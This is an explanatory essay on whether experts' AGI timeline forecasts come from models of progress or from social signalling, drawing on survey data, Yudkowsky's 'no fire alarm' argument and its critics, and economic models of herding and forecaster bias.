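# Do experts' AI timelines come from models or from social signalling?

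## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what can lie behind the number?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do the work that people do. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and members of the public all make these forecasts, and governments and investors plan around them. The forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, includes leaders of frontier AI laboratories among the forecasters who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) within one to four years. The published researchers in a large survey that the review cites gave an even chance of a similar milestone by 2047.

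Part of this spread comes from people forecasting different events under similar names, and part from disagreement about how the field advances. But a speaker may also choose a date to suit the listeners, or come up with one when asked, without basing it on any view of how the field advances. These cases are hard to tell apart because the number looks the same in each.

### A curve over years

A forecaster who is unsure when machines will reach a milestone can still give, for each year, the probability that they will have reached it by then. The probability for a later year cannot be lower than for an earlier one, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Statisticians call the resulting curve a cumulative distribution function, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats it as what an ideal forecaster would supply.

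A hypothetical forecaster gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2090. If a journalist wants a single year, she will say 2042, her median. A reader of the article cannot tell that she sees a 10% chance of the event by 2030, which might be reason enough for a government to prepare now. The reader also cannot tell that she sees a 10% chance that it happens after 2090 or never. Her forecast is lopsided too, with twelve years between the first two points and forty-eight between the last two. If she had given 10% by 2039 and 90% by 2046, her median could still be 2042, but a planner would have a much narrower range of likely dates to prepare for.

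Her median will also move even if she doesn't change her mind. Suppose 2030 ends and the milestone has not arrived. She must drop the 10% she had placed on the years up to then and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. Her new median lies where her old curve reached 55% (the lost 10% plus half of 90%), which is 2048 on a straight line between her last two points. So the milestone was 16 years away when she spoke in 2026 and is about 18 years away at the end of 2030, although she has been consistent. A common complaint is that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever somebody asks. Sarma and colleagues list this tendency among the biases of expert forecasts, though they admit that the finding rests on limited data. A receding date may well be a sign of empty forecasting, but an honest forecaster with a long-tailed curve will produce one too.

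Survey designers collect a few points on each researcher's probability curve, using one of two kinds of question. A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for the year (by when is there a 50% chance?), while a fixed-years question gives a year and asks for the probability (how likely is it within 20 years?). If someone has a curve in mind, their answers to both kinds of question will lie on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%. The method handles extreme answers less well. When some respondents wrote "never", the analysts entered 100 million years.

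### The event at the end of the curve

A curve means little unless the forecaster knows which event it is for. Two definitions of the event recur throughout the debate. Both come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also had respondents assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the HLMI timeline is conditional on that assumption. A researcher who fears a great war in the 2030s should set that fear aside when answering, and might give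 a later date outside the survey without contradicting herself.

Full automation of labour, or FAOL, arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Again, the question is about what is feasible. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Yet respondents have consistently placed FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. One possible reason is that they read the question as asking when machines will actually take the jobs. This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording rules out a deployment requirement. Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of the human researchers, who checked it.

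Other surveys define the milestone differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition Grace and her co-authors adapted in 2016, asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) accepted "every or almost every task". The word "almost" could make the forecast date many years earlier if the last few tasks are the hardest. If the definition is loose enough, some respondents may think the milestone has already been reached. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, under a definition that requires performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

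Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

### Who gets asked

Most of the statistics come from published researchers. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied, about 15%. The team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely as average to reply. The most recent round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 with 1,580 respondents in the analysis, has a similar weakness. Portfolio's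 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

This is unfortunate, because staff at the frontier laboratories see systems before anyone else. They share their timelines mainly in interviews, essays and social media posts, under their own names and where their employers can read them. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, answer privately, and AI Impacts publishes only anonymised data.

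A third group, superforecasters, are generalists who know less about AI but have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts sometimes differ from those of AI specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters. Some researchers also survey the public. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh asked both experts and non-experts when they expected HLMI, and the Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

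Even among specialists, forecasts depend on which group is surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found statistically significant differences between the conferences in every forecast. Those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave more optimistic timelines and were more confident in them. They may have had better models, they may have attended because they already expected human-level AI soon, or they may have absorbed the views they heard there. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

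### Three sources of an answer

An expert who names a date may be reporting the result of an explicit model, which is a stated account of what drives progress that implies a forecast and rules out some outcomes. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, estimated how much computation a human-level system might need, using the human brain as one reference point, and projected when that much would be available. Her date depends on assumptions about hardware, spending and efficiency, so a critic can change one and see how far the date moves. Few experts have a model this elaborate. But a researcher who thinks that current systems lack one particular ability, and that the field needs about fifteen years to supply it, also has a model, and it commits her to saying that certain things will not happen before then.

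An expert may also believe one thing and say another because of who is listening. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, alleged in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's allegation, and it concerns the danger of AI rather than its date, but it illustrates how what experts say could differ from what they believe. With timelines, a founder who is raising money has a reason to name an early year, while a professor with a reputation for caution has a reason to name a late one.

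The remaining possibility is that the expert has no settled belief and makes up a number because someone wants one. There is some evidence that this is common. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The whole questionnaire took around 16 minutes and covered many other topics. And 196 people gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible if the probabilities are cumulative. This evidence is not conclusive, because a researcher can bring years of experience to a question she has never considered, and some of the 196 probably misread the form. Seven of them gave figures that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing one event among several periods. Still, many respondents were plainly not reporting a forecast they already had.

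People often confuse the altered belief with the improvised number, since neither is an honest report of a model. The two also overlap in practice. Social signalling means choosing an answer for what it shows about the speaker, whether or not the speaker expects it to come true, so someone with no view can signal by saying "thirty years" because it sounds level-headed. The two cases differ in whether the respondent has a private answer. Anonymity or a reward for accuracy might bring out a private answer if there is one, but pressing a respondent who has none will only produce another number.

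The distinction already helps us interpret ESPAI. Respondents knew that their answers would be anonymous, and they received $50 (or an equivalent gift to charity) whatever they wrote, so they had little to gain by pleasing anyone. Some may still have wanted to influence what the world would read as the opinion of their field. But when answers to this survey look incoherent, improvisation seems the more likely cause.

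Four observations would help to tell the sources apart.

| Observation | Model, honestly reported | Belief altered for an audience | Number made up on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person say what will not happen soon? | Yes, with reasons | Yes in private; in public, only what fits the stated date | Hardly, or by another guess |
| Does the answer survive rewording? | Mostly | Mostly, if the audience stays the same | No, it follows the wording |
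| Does it survive a change of audience? | Yes | No, it moves towards what each audience approves of | It varies, but without a pattern unless the audience supplies a hint |
| What does a reward for accuracy do? | Little | Moves the answer towards the private belief, if the reward outweighs the social cost | May prompt some thought, with no earlier belief to return to |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A person with an honest model may be so uncertain that she rules out very little. The invented forecaster above gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, so she cannot call it impossible, though she should still be able to name some feats that would astonish her next year. An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded may come from a model, but it may also be a practised public line. To show that the audience matters, researchers need to compare the same person's answers in front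 of two audiences, and they seldom have that data. The conference survey compared different people, who had chosen which conference to attend. Rewards are awkward to use because someone has to wait for the event before paying out.

Knowing where a forecast came from doesn't settle whether it is right. An honest forecaster can have a poor model, or a reasonable one with inputs that go out of date. Cotra's report put the median around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, progress has since been faster than the report assumed, so Cotra and others who updated the estimates moved them earlier. One can think the first date was too late without doubting her sincerity. A founder who says 2030 purely to impress investors would still be right if the predicted AI arrived that year.

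## Do confident AI timelines rest on a model of progress?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks confident AI timelines mostly don't rest on a model of progress. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he answered people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. He argued that no such moment would come, partly because the experts who were supposed to recognise it were not really forecasting when they gave long timelines.

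The title alludes to a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In Yudkowsky's telling, students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows the others have too, so they can leave without losing face. Yudkowsky expects the signs of approaching AGI to resemble the smoke, in that people will always be able to dispute them and a researcher who reacts will always risk looking foolish.

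### The least impressive feat

Yudkowsky supports this with a story from a conference. Most of the famous AI researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. During audience questions, he asked the panel to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they felt very sure nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which a program had recently scored between 50 and 60%. This panellist felt quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years with any technique.

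Yudkowsky gives more weight to the panellists' silence than to their answers. He thinks they began to consult their sense of how the field progresses only after he asked his question, and he credits them with noticing how little they could rule out. Before that, in his account, they had been disparaging hype and earning predictable applause. His claim is narrower than his slogan, "I think we're looking at no models". He grants that the panellists had some rough intuitions about progress, but doubts that they had used them to arrive at "decades".

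The argument has six steps:

1. The panellists were confident that AGI would not arrive for decades.
2. Nobody is entitled to that confidence without a model of progress that rules things out over long periods.
3. Two years of research are easier to foresee than ten, so a person with such a model can also rule out much weaker feats over two years.
4. A person who had reached the long date by way of the model would have some of these feats ready to name.
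5. The panellists had none ready.
6. So their confidence came from somewhere else, and the likeliest source is a sense of what one is supposed to say.

He also cites a survey in which answers to two similar questions put the date with a 50% chance 44 and 121 years away, and he takes the gap as a further sign that the numbers are invented. He says that most talk of AGI being *near* lacks a model. He offers no better date, because he thinks people can rarely time such a development more than a year or two ahead.

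This limits whom the argument applies to. A forecaster who spreads her probability from next year to the next century has ruled out very little, so she doesn't need to give Yudkowsky a list. But one who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2028 should be able to do something similar, by naming a feat so modest that she will give up the date if nobody has managed it a year from now. Yudkowsky doesn't report asking anyone for such a feat, so his anecdote is evidence only about people who expected a long wait.

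### From ten years to two

Step 3 is less secure than it looks. If AGI will not exist in ten years, it will not exist in two, so every panellist could have correctly answered "AGI". But Yudkowsky had asked for the *weakest* feat still out of reach, and a person can be confident that AGI is more than ten years away without knowing which feat that is. Similarly, a sports fan can be certain that nobody will run a marathon in under an hour this decade and have no idea whether the record will fall next year.

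A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), a reply to Yudkowsky, made the point by noting that scientists can project the long-term climate without being able to predict the weather. But this comparison helps the panellists less than it seems to, because climate projections concern averages, in which daily variations largely cancel out, and researchers can check the physics behind them against a long record. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so one unexpected discovery could bring it forward by years without anything offsetting the effect.

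Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of Yudkowsky's essay, gives better examples of views that put AGI decades away but imply almost nothing about the next two years. Problems might become exponentially harder, so that progress slows. Companies might pursue whatever is profitable, which might not lead to AGI. Or AGI might need a kind of thought that machine learning cannot supply, however many practical tasks it masters. When a computer wins at Go, someone who holds this last view will mainly conclude that Go was easier than people had believed. Mowshowitz also describes watching two well-informed people build models and assign probabilities to work through a disagreement about timelines, without ever bringing up concrete short-term predictions.

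Another commenter objected that if every success is taken to show only that the task was easy, nothing short of AGI can count against a distant date. Probability theory limits this kind of reasoning, because a person's confidence today must equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. For example, a researcher might be 60% sure that AGI is more than thirty years away and give some feat a 30% chance of being achieved within two years. If failure would raise her confidence to 66%, success has to lower it to 46%, because 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 46 = 60. If she says that neither result would change her confidence, she can't cite the failure as evidence that AGI is distant.

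Many sceptics do cite the failures of current systems. Yudkowsky lists this among three standard reasons given in popular articles by heads of AI laboratories, who say that they work with these systems every day and see how stupid they still are. If a researcher says that AGI is decades away because machines lack common sense and will go on lacking it, she has ruled out every feat that needs common sense, including some that a child can manage, and it is fair to ask her to name one. A researcher who only expects progress to slow down hasn't ruled out any particular feat. Yudkowsky's question is therefore a good test of one kind of long timeline and a poor test of others, and he doesn't say which kind the panellists held.

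### Reasons to hesitate

Even a panellist with an excellent model might have gone quiet. Mowshowitz writes that "it is entirely unfair to expect a queued up answer". Someone with a detailed model could, if asked, work out the chance of a robot emptying a dishwasher within two years. To name the *least impressive* impossible feat, she has to search through all the feats she can think of. She must first decide what "very confident" means, since some people use it for 90% and others for 99%. She must also decide whether an impressive feat is one that researchers find difficult or one that the public admires. A commenter with a doctorate in physics admitted to having trouble even parsing the question, and thought they might panic in front of an audience.

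A panellist who answers aloud looks foolish if somebody achieves the feat and gains very little if nobody does. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was also in the room. Yudkowsky remarks, half joking, that anyone who named too easy a feat could expect Hassabis to have DeepMind do it.

Some readers still thought the question was fair. One pointed out that influential people were meeting to settle what to do about AI, and that it is also unfair to tell such a meeting, without a model, that AGI is far away. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but the silence still isn't informative, because a panel with models might also pause for some seconds when asked an awkward question in front of a crowd. The change of tone is slightly stronger evidence, since people who had been sure about decades became unsure about two years, but the story is one questioner's recollection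 of one session.

Even if the panellists had no model, they may not have been playing to the audience. In the same essay, Yudkowsky suspects that researchers who call AGI decades away are estimating how long it would take to build with their current tools and knowledge. They can't see where to start, and they know how many hours it takes to get even a modest system working. These observations can be accurate and still be a bad guide to when AGI will arrive, because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter for the smallest N such that a single graduate student in 2017 could do in a week everything the research community could do with neural networks N years earlier. The most common answer was five.

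A researcher who makes this mistake believes what she says, so she would give the same date anonymously. A reward for accuracy would help only if it made her reconsider her method. Mowshowitz still suspects that incentives explain most long public timelines.

### Models that do not supply a date

Sarah Constantin, one of the people Yudkowsky was criticising, replied in a long comment under the essay. She was working on applications of AI and thought that AGI was probably further away than he did. She conceded that most of her intuitions that AI was far away did not come with timelines, and that when people pressed her for dates, the numbers she made up contradicted one another.

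But she had reasons for thinking strong AI was far off. On the benchmarks she had looked at, performance usually rose in proportion to computing power, which suggested to her that researchers were mostly progressing by using more of it. The systems of 2017 were very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. And she expected intelligence to require something more "conceptual" than pattern recognition, which would take new theoretical breakthroughs whose timing she could not guess. She also felt confident that strong AI would not arrive within five to ten years using only concepts in papers already published by 2017.

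Constantin had a model, but no way to get from "we need new ideas" to a year, so she made up her numbers. An analyst who saw only her inconsistent dates would have wrongly concluded that she had no view of how the field advances. Her exclusion, which is fairly bold, covers the ten years to October 2027. People may well disagree about whether it held, because they will have to decide which of the many techniques that engineers have added since 2017 count as new concepts.

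By contrast, a model can give a date while ruling out very little. Another commenter, a MIRI researcher called Scott, asked readers to imagine rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is twenty at the start and still twenty just before the roll that succeeds, and the person rolling has made no mistake. If each roll stands for a year of research with a 5% chance of producing AGI, the chance that AGI arrives within two years is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. The chance is slightly above one half within fourteen years and about 64% within twenty.

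A forecaster with this model can honestly give a date fourteen or twenty years away, year after year, and have no warning before AGI arrives. But she cannot say that AGI is certainly decades off, because she gives it a better than even chance within twenty years. Yudkowsky was objecting to confidence, and her forecast is the least confident of the distant forecasts considered here, so his objection does not apply to her.

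### Wright and Fermi

Yudkowsky also argues from history that people can be very close to a breakthrough and not know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people who know most can't see a breakthrough coming, Yudkowsky says, people with average knowledge are unlikely to. He says that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He accepts that people have also correctly predicted long waits.

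*Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird 2020) examines both stories. The evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, when the contrast with his later success made a good story. He may have embellished or misremembered the remark, or he may have been venting frustration in 1901 rather than making a forecast. Fermi had told his colleague Leo Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said 10%. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so one such event is poor evidence that Fermi was a bad forecaster.

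Aird mainly worries about how the examples were chosen. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have all used Fermi's remark, and Yudkowsky and Ord have both used the Wright story too. Anyone who looks for embarrassing forecasts will find a handful whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, so we can't tell which from a handful. Readers of Aird's post replied that he hadn't shown any of the stories to be false. One argued that an expert who calls a 10% chance "remote" misleads the public just as badly as one who gets the chance wrong. Another suggested that if flight and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2% of those inventions took almost everyone by surprise.

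These replies seem right, though limited. The two cases show that a leading expert can expect a breakthrough to take a long time, or to fail, shortly before it happens. They don't show how often experts make this mistake, and they provide little evidence that social pressure leads experts to predict late dates. Wright made his remark to his brother, if he made it at all, and Fermi understood the physics as well as anyone alive and gave a probability when asked.

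### How the two predictions turned out

Both feats named on the panel had a deadline, so they can be scored. Yudkowsky names neither the conference nor the panellists who answered, but a reader guessed that it was the meeting at Asilomar in California earlier in 2017. The programme for that meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *BAI 2017*, lists a session on 7 January 2017 about whether and when human-level AI will arrive, with Hassabis on the panel. If this was the occasion, which seems likely, the two years ended in January 2019. That date roughly fits Yudkowsky's essay, since he wrote that one panellist had a year left and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay nine months after the meeting.

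A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test gives a program one sentence from each pair, so guessing scores 50%, while people score around 95%. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010, hoping that only a machine with common sense could pass. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) adds a score from 2018.

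| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The best program in a competition scores 58% on 60 related pronoun problems |
| January 2017 | Probable date of the panel |
| 2018 | A program scores 57.1% on the standard set of schemas |
| January 2019 | The two years end |
| May 2019 | Kocijan and co-workers reach 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi and co-workers reach 90.1% |

The panellist was right, since nobody is on record as having reached 80% within the two years. Yudkowsky pointed to a paper from within 44 days of the conference that "gets up to 70%", which would be the highest of these scores from that period. That is hard to reconcile with the history in Kocijan and colleagues, where the first system to do much better than chance is from May 2019. Perhaps the 70% came from a different set of problems. But the 90% result came only ten months after the deadline, so the same prediction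 over three years would have failed. There was also little warning in the scores, which stayed near chance for years and then went from 72.5% to 90.1% in six months.

Programs eventually passed the test without doing what Levesque hoped it would require. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, who wrote many of the schemas, concluded that a program can solve them without common-sense reasoning. Other researchers had found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. For instance, people speak of repairing a roof much more often than a tree. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this narrow task without making progress on the problem of understanding.

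A researcher can do badly on Yudkowsky's question because she misjudges the tasks, even if she has a sound view of how fast the field is moving. The panellist may have been right that machines would lack common sense for a long time and still have overestimated how long they would fail the test. To name a feat that needs a missing ability, you have to know which feats need it, and the test's designers got this wrong after thinking about it for years. Yudkowsky himself makes a similar point when he says that the first impressive feats machines achieve will be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

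The dishwasher prediction seems to have held by a wider margin, although the panellist didn't say whether one rehearsed success in a familiar kitchen would count. In January 2026, seven years after the deadline, the robotics company Figure still presented it as an achievement that its humanoid robot could unload and reload a dishwasher without human help. Figure's own demonstration is weak evidence of how reliably the robot would handle dishes over a year of ordinary use.

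One panellist picked emptying a dishwasher, in public and within a minute or so, and evidently knew something about which tasks are hard for robots. The task is about as unimpressive as household work gets, so it was not the kind of safe choice that Yudkowsky might say a cautious person can always find. Still, two correct answers are not many. One reader of the essay proposed putting the question to machine-learning researchers in a survey, where they would have time to think and Hassabis would not be listening.

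## Why might an expert state a timeline they do not believe?

A confidential survey would produce different timelines only if some researchers say one thing in front of people like Hassabis and another in private. Psychologists have studied how people adjust their answers to look good and how people misjudge what others in their group think. Economists have studied what forecasters gain by agreeing with rivals or contradicting them. Little of this work concerns AI, and the mechanisms don't all shift stated timelines in the same direction.

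### Looking good to others and to oneself

People who answer surveys tend to overstate what they think others approve of and understate what others might dislike, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The familiar cases are about conduct, such as people claiming to have voted when they didn't. But a date for AGI can also affect what others think of the person who gives it. A professor may worry that her colleagues will think her a crank if she says "five years", and an engineer at an AI start-up may worry that saying "fifty years" will make his colleagues wonder why he works there.

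Psychologists distinguish impression management, in which people knowingly say something other than what they believe, from self-deception, in which they come to believe the flattering answer. Self-deceived experts do, strictly speaking, believe the timelines they state, but they hold them because they are comfortable and would have struggled to reach them from the evidence.

Anonymity should undo impression management because it removes the audience, but an expert who has deceived himself will write the same date on an anonymous form. Asking him to bet on it might work better. Yudkowsky compares such people to a sports fan who predicts that his city's team will win but backs down when offered a bet. On this account, the fan isn't lying, because he has mistaken the pleasure of saying that his team will win for an expectation that it will.

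### Three students and the smoke

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group privately doubt something but wrongly conclude that everyone else believes it, because they see one another act as if it were true. The standard illustration is Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment. In one version, the experimenters put three students together without any actors, and five of eight such groups failed to report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

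Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had been as ready to act, at least one would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three groups in eight, though nobody had told these students to look calm. Pluralistic ignorance may not be the whole explanation, since each student may also have left it to the others to respond.

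AI researchers could end up in the same position. Suppose everyone in a department privately expects AGI in fifteen years but has only ever heard colleagues say "many decades". Each of them says "many decades" too, which reinforces the others' mistaken impression of what their colleagues believe. The same could happen at a company where people say 2028 and those who doubt it keep quiet.

Publishing an anonymous poll should correct experts' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think. AI Impacts has been publishing anonymous answers from researchers for years, so a large and lasting misunderstanding seems less likely, at least among people who read the results. Some confusion evidently remains. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected written reasons from the 339 experts on LEAP, two of whom can hardly both be right about where their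 colleagues stand. One saw a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while the other called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

### Herding and standing out

A forecaster who knows exactly what the crowd thinks may also follow it to protect her reputation. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explain why in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), using the example of company managers. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusions because they have good information about the same world, while poor managers have only noise and tend to differ. An outsider who can't observe ability directly will therefore take agreement as a sign of it. A bad investment looks like bad luck if other managers made it too, but like incompetence if a manager made it alone. She may therefore follow the others even against her own information.

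Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that how a forecaster distorts her forecasts can depend on whether her clients expect her to. In one of their models, clients judge her by how close her private information seems to have been to the outcome. Her best guess of the outcome lies somewhere between that information and what everyone already expected. So if clients take her forecast at face value, she gains by pretending that her information was closer to the common expectation than it was. Once clients see through this, it stops working, and her forecasts end up vaguer but not slanted. An expert who will only say "decades" could be vague for a similar reason, or she could just be uncertain.

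Rewards can also lead forecasters who agree with each other to publish different forecasts. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who share all their information and agree on the chances of each outcome. Some of their customers follow forecasts closely and care about long-run accuracy. Others buy only occasionally, from whoever did best last time. The economists respond by publishing different forecasts, distributed much like the probabilities they all agree on.

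An expert competing for a prize may do better by naming a less likely date that fewer rivals have chosen. Suppose ten forecasters all think there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s, a 50% chance that it arrives in the 2040s and a 20% chance that it arrives later. Those who name the right period will split one prize equally. If all ten name the 2040s, each can expect 5% of the prize, and anyone who switches alone to the 2030s can expect 30%. Once three forecasters name the 2030s, five name the 2040s and two name a later period, each expects 10% and nobody can do better by switching. A newspaper reader would think the forecasters disagreed, although all ten hold the same beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

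Laster and his co-authors checked their model against twenty years of published forecasts of US economic growth. The average forecast beat virtually every individual forecaster, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had good reason to stay near it. Many forecasters still often strayed far from it. Independent forecasters, who presumably gain more from publicity, strayed further than those working for banks or industrial firms, as the model predicts.

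If reputation matters, a forecaster's behaviour should also change over a career. In a 1995 working paper, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, the economist Owen Lamont found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used forecasts that *Business Week* collected between 1971 and 1992 from 118 economists and 15 models. With every ten years of experience, a forecaster's prediction of growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, which is sizeable when growth is often only 2 or 3%. Forecasters who wanted only to be accurate would have no reason to drift in this way, but concern for their reputation might well lead them to play safe when young and take risks once established.

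But the pattern depends on the survey. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a reply from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, repeated Lamont's test on the bank's own survey and got contradictory results, which it attributes to a difference in method between the surveys. That difference may be anonymity, since the Philadelphia survey releases individual forecasts without names. If so, comparing the two surveys is a rough test of anonymity, and the effect of reputation disappears when nobody can see who made each forecast. But the surveys also differ in other ways, including who takes part.

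It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI. Growth figures come out every year, so an economist who makes an unusual forecast can be proved right or wrong within months. Someone who predicts AGI in 2060 will probably never be held to that date, but the praise or ridicule comes immediately. An AI forecaster can therefore benefit from a bold date without ever being right, unlike the economists in the contest model.

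### What a report of 25% conceals

A simple formula shows how much damage such incentives could do. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it for AI researchers. Suppose that an expert privately gives a probability p that AGI will exist by 2040, and that the respectable figure among her listeners is c. She dislikes misstating her view, and she dislikes sounding odd. She picks the report r that makes the following sum as small as possible:

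(r − p)² + λ(r − c)²

The first term is the discomfort of departing from her belief and the second is the discomfort of departing from the respectable figure. The number λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to the second compared with the first. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives 2(r − p) + 2λ(r − c) = 0, and therefore

r = (p + λc) / (1 + λ)

The expert reports a weighted average of the probability she believes and the one her listeners find respectable. If she believes 40%, her listeners find 10% respectable, and she cares equally about both (λ = 1), she reports 25%.

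A reader who sees only the 25% has one equation and three unknowns. Rearranging gives p = r + λ(r − c). If the reader knows that the respectable figure is 10%, this becomes p = 25 + 15λ, in per cent. An expert who reports 25% believes 25% if she doesn't care about her listeners (λ = 0), 40% if λ = 1, and 70% if λ = 3. The reader can infer that she believes at least 25%, unless she enjoys standing out, which makes λ negative. With λ = −0.25, an expert who believes about 21% will exaggerate her distance from the respectable 10% and report 25%. A reader who doesn't know whether λ is positive or negative can't tell whether to adjust the reported figure up or down.

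Asking more experts doesn't help if they all face the same respectable figure and care about it equally, because their average report will be off by as much as one expert's would be. They also look more united than they are, because the formula divides every difference of opinion by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, two experts who disagree by 40 percentage points will publish figures only 20 points apart.

LEAP's data loosely limit how far experts could have shifted their answers towards a respectable figure. Murphy and her co-authors asked for the probability that, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. If 60% had been the respectable figure for everyone and λ had been 1, an expert reporting 81% would privately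 have believed 102%, which is impossible. So the experts can't all have shifted their answers that far towards the median. The data would still fit a smaller shift, or different respectable figures for different kinds of expert.

Hearing the same expert address a second audience is more useful than hearing a second expert. Suppose that the same woman tells investors 55%, and that they consider 70% respectable. A reader who has both reports and knows both respectable figures can see that her report rose by 30 points, from 25% to 55%, when the respectable figure rose by 60 points, from 10% to 70%. She therefore gives the respectable figure half of the total weight, so λ = 1, and her belief is 2 × 25 − 10 = 40%. In practice the reader would have to guess the respectable figures and assume that she cares equally about pleasing both audiences.

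The respectable figure might be the average of what people said last time. Suppose everyone in a field comes to believe 40% when their last public statements averaged 10%. With λ = 1, they will say 25% in the next round, then 32.5%, then a little over 36%. Their statements trail their beliefs but gradually catch up. Pressure can keep the two apart permanently only if something else holds the respectable figure in place, such as funders who remember earlier disappointments.

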